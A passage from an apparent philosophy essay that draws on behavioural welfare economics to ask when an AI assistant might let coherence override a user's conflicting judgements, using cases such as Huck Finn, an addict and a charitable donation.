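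Infante and colleagues object that this assumes an "inner rational agent", with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They imagine Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but these facts may not determine which is better for him overall. If they don't, he makes no mistake by taking whichever is at the front, so removing all of Joe's errors might leave his choices just as inconsistent.

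They read Savage's answer to Allais the same way. They think his question about the eleven tickets only gave him a third preference to reconcile with the other two. He was entitled to trust that preference most, but nothing shows that doing so was the one correct way to settle the conflict.

A defender of purification can drop the inner agent and define the corrected preferences as the consistent set closest to the person's current ones. This avoids the doubtful psychology, but several consistent sets may be equally close, as could happen with the woman's three claims.

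Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim called regularisation. Economists who map unemployment may have to give one address to someone with two homes, but they don't claim to know where the person really lives. A doctor could likewise make a patient's answers consistent to use them, without claiming to have found the patient's true preferences. The woman's assistant could do this too, as long as it kept her original claims and didn't tell her the consistent version was what she had wanted all along.

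*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the main difference between the rival approaches to their choice of axiom. Roughly, some economists assume that what is good for people doesn't depend on irrelevant features of the context, while others assume that people's own choices should determine what is good for them. It is hard to keep both assumptions when choices depend on those features.

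Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, stay as close to people's choices as they can. Under their rule, a planner may treat A as better than B only if the person never chooses B when A is available. If the choices conflict, the planner leaves A and B unranked.

The rule can't produce a cycle. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. Someone who had to choose one of the three couldn't follow the rule, because whichever they chose, another available option would rank higher.

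The coffee drinker prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one. Suppose she takes three lumps when she can have any of the cups. The rule still ranks three above one, and one above two, because none of her choices goes against either ranking. It doesn't rank two against three, because she has chosen each when the other was available, and leaving that pair unranked removes the cycle without overruling her.

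The drawback is that the rule gives very little guidance for people who often contradict themselves. The woman with the three budgets sometimes chose each of them over each of the others, so the rule wouldn't rank them at all, but her assistant would still have to propose one.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore let planners ignore choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, but this doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. Bernheim and Rangel also argue that addictive drugs disrupt the brain system that predicts rewards, so that cues associated with the drug trigger bad predictions. If they are right, the state of the addict's brain makes a morning wish to abstain a better guide than a midnight craving, regardless of where the two desires fall in Frankfurt's levels.

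They are more cautious about two other ways of resolving conflicts between a person's choices. A planner could keep only the coherent choices, but any behaviour looks coherent if you look at a small enough part of it. Or it could follow the majority of the person's choices, but the person may see most clearly on the unusual occasion. Huck, for example, has accepted slavery all his life and refuses to go along with it once.

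### Testing for mistakes

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of finding choices that someone with the same values but better reasoning would have made differently. In the main experiment, 999 people chose between options such as a sure amount and a chance of winning $30. They also made similar-looking choices that involved no risk. In these, one option might pay a fixed amount that people had to calculate, so there was always a right answer.

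One test was whether people understood their options, and a second was how confident they were. A third was whether the same pattern appeared in the choices without risk, where it would have to be a mistake.

The tests gave conflicting results. With real risks, people chose the safe amount much more often than they would have if they cared only about the average payout. People who understood their options did this at least as much as the others, so the first test gave no reason to call it a mistake. People with low confidence took the safe option 43% of the time, compared with 78% for the rest, which suggests that taking the risk was the mistake. But people also favoured the simple, safe-looking option in the choices without risk, which suggests that caution was the mistake.

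Bernheim and colleagues found problems with both of the broader tests. In a follow-up, they asked 600 people why they weren't fully confident in some of their choices. In only 22% of the risky choices, the main reasons implied that people thought they might have chosen badly. In half, a main reason was just that the option they picked was risky. The third test did badly because many people had mistaken the choices without risk for gambles, and the pattern mostly disappeared among people who hadn't made that mistake.

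Checking people's understanding worked better, but it missed about a quarter of the clear mistakes in the choices that involved no risk. Bernheim and colleagues still prefer a test that misses mistakes to one that finds mistakes where there are none, because a planner may use the result to overrule somebody.

These experiments concern small gambles, where understanding is easy to check. But the finding about confidence is still a reason to doubt that a learner should drop whichever judgement a person is least sure of. If the woman says she is only fairly sure that she may buy the suit, the reason may be that she expects to feel guilty afterwards, not that she thinks the judgement is wrong.

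Bernheim and colleagues also doubt that evidence can ever show that someone has the wrong objectives. If a person knows all the health risks of sugary drinks and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, more facts won't prove them wrong. This is a sensible limit on economists who study drinks, but it can't be the only limit on an AI system, because the system would then have to accept the objectives of a well-informed slaveholder.

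### Conditions for an override

These disputes suggest seven conditions that a learner might check before it lets coherence override a judgement:

1. The conflict is literal.
2. The person picks the same repair after hearing both sides in either order.
3. The judgement that would go has a discrediting explanation.
4. One repair clearly costs least.
5. The case is ordinary, not extreme.
6. The person can undo the result.
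7. The override doesn't harm anyone else.

When a conflict is literal, the assistant has to act against one of the judgements anyway, so it isn't imposing its own taste for order. People can live with other kinds of incoherence. Infante and colleagues mention someone who refuses every trade, whatever she owns. Her choices don't fit any fixed ranking, but a dealer can't take her money. Still, a literal conflict shows only that one of the judgements must be overridden, not which one. Requiring a literal conflict also does nothing about prejudices that are consistent, like Edwards's views on hell.

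If someone picks the same repair whichever side they hear first, we have good reason to think the choice is their own. That matters because people who accept a rule often decline to follow it when they see what it implies. Relying on such choices also fits the idea of taking only the steps towards coherence that a person endorses. But people can be consistently wrong. The slaveholder could hear the arguments in any order and decide each time that "all men" didn't include the men he owned. The repairs people find easiest are often the ones that let them carry on as before, even after they have heard both sides.

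When someone's judgements conflict, an explanation that discredits one of them shows which to give up, but the desire for coherence can't show this. The clearest cases involve a false belief. De Font-Reaulx asks what an AI should do for someone who smokes only because they think it hardly affects their health. He leaves the question open, but the AI can at least tell them the facts before it buys the cigarettes. Explanations that don't involve a factual error are riskier, because people are good at finding discrediting explanations for views they already dislike. An AI should therefore use one only if the person would also reject the cause of their judgement as a reason for it.

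People lose something they care about whenever they give up a judgement, and choosing the repair with the smallest loss respects that. But somebody has to decide whose losses count. Huck considers only his own. He works out that he would have felt just as bad if he had turned Jim in, and concludes that there is no point in learning to do right, but the two choices are far from equal if Jim's freedom counts too.

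People learn their principles from ordinary cases, so they have some reason to trust them there. They have much less reason to trust them in a world with a vast number of lizards, which nobody has ever had to deal with. A learner that applied someone's principle far outside the cases that person knows could make enormous mistakes. However, people may have practised judging a familiar case badly, as with slavery when it was ordinary in Missouri.

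Assistants will make mistakes, so it is sensible to demand more evidence before they do something permanent. But doing nothing can also have permanent effects. The woman can return a suit, but she probably can't get a donation back. Yet if the assistant waits for her to decide, a child whom the money would have saved may die. A learner that counted only the effects of its own actions would leave things as they are too often.

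The reason to protect other people is that the woman's wish to be consistent gives her assistant no right to harm someone who never shared it. Protecting them is the most important condition on the list and the one an assistant is least able to learn from its user. Huck worries a great deal about third parties, including Miss Watson and the man who owns Jim's children. An assistant that relied on his view of whose interests count would protect the slave owners. To protect Jim, it needs some moral views that didn't come from Huck.

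### Where the conditions disagree

We can test the conditions by supposing that the assistant sides with the principle, or with the addict's wish to abstain, in each of five cases:

| Condition | Huck reports Jim | The slaveholder frees his slaves | The addict doesn't get the drug | The woman's money goes to the child | Someone accepts world Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal conflict | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
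| Same repair in either order | Probably | Probably not | Yes, when sober | Unknown | Unlikely |
| Discredited judgement | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Clearly cheapest repair | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinary case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result can be undone | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| No harm to others | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Some of these entries are debatable. I don't count Huck's conflict as literal, because his beliefs are consistent and a feeling stops him. The slaveholder's conflict is literal only if he admits that the people he owns are men. The addict's is literal because nobody can carry out both his morning request and his midnight one.

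The unwilling addict meets every condition, at least if he asked for help while sober. His assistant has a strong case for refusing to find him the drug tonight. It should still watch for signs that he has changed his mind while calm. It may also need to involve a doctor, because sudden withdrawal from some drugs is dangerous.

Nobody else in the table meets all seven conditions, so an assistant that insisted on all of them would do nothing about slavery. Counting the conditions wouldn't be much better, because they aren't equally important. Huck's case and the slaveholder's show which ones matter most. If the assistant relied on what each of them would choose after hearing both sides, Huck might well report Jim, and the slaveholder would probably keep his slaves. Huck can't think of any argument for his friend, and he would find it hard to follow one the assistant supplied. The assistant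 would get both cases right if it looked at where the judgements came from and who gets hurt.

The assistant doesn't need to change the slaveholder's values for him. It can accurately record that he wants to own people while refusing to help him do it. The reason to refuse is the harm to the people he owns, so it should refuse even if he gives up his principle about equality and becomes perfectly consistent. His inconsistency just gives the assistant something to argue with him about. Likewise, if Huck asks the assistant to send a message to the slave hunters, it can decline without deciding whether his conscience or his sympathy reflects who he really is.

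The woman's case is closer. Her claims literally conflict and the purchase is ordinary, but nobody knows which claim she would give up after a fair discussion. A critic can say that self-interest explains why she thinks she may buy the suit. She can answer that people have a legitimate interest in how they spend their own wages, and that this interest supports her judgement as well as causing it. The assistant also shouldn't give away money she can't get back merely because she once said that there is no important difference between the two children.

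She might object that the distant child is a third party too, so protecting others seems to favour sending the money. That depends on whether failing to help someone counts as harming them, which is much of what Singer and his critics disagree about. An assistant that settled this question to apply the condition would also have settled her three claims. It can refuse to help anyone enslave a man without taking a side on how much people owe to strangers.

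In the example of the three worlds, the override fails almost every condition. The conflict is literal, but the case is very far from ordinary life, and people in world A would lose wonderful lives. Huemer argues that the intuition against Z is unreliable because people can't imagine very large numbers, so they underestimate how much good a huge population of slightly happy creatures contains. That may be true, but the same weakness could affect how people judge the principles that lead to Z. As long as nobody has to choose between the worlds, a learner can leave the conflict unresolved. If a powerful system ever faced such a choice, the fact that three plausible principles favoured Z would be a very poor reason to choose it.

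### What it costs to ask

In the woman's case, the obvious answer is to ask her. Asking can improve a decision as well as inform the assistant. Bernheim and colleagues had some people describe their options in a table before each choice, and had others do so only after making all their choices. In the choices without risk, people who filled in the table first made mistakes 11% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. They chose better without being told which option to pick, because they had to look carefully at what was on offer.

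That experiment had right answers, so it was clear that the question had helped. When there is no agreed answer, the assistant can see that a question has changed someone's mind, but not whether the change is an improvement. Asking Huck who owned Jim would have strengthened his resolve to report Jim, and asking who his friends were would have weakened it, though both are fair questions.

Questions also take time and attention, and a rough calculation shows when they are worth it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the assistant's default is wrong, and a 50% chance that asking would reveal this. If the default is to order a suit that costs £20 to return, asking saves the woman 0.4 × 0.5 × £20 = £4 on average, which may not be worth an interruption. If the default is to give away £500, asking saves her £100 on average. The calculation counts only her money. It leaves out the distant child,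 because including the child would require a view about the thing she is unsure of. But it explains why an assistant should ask before doing something expensive and permanent, and can leave questions about a returnable suit until she is less busy.

Sometimes there isn't time to ask. The two men in the boat want an answer from Huck at once, and if he hands Jim over he can't take it back. If he lies, he can still paddle ashore in the morning and tell someone. An assistant that had no idea which of Huck's judgements to trust would have reason to keep quiet, both to protect Jim's freedom and to keep the choice open.
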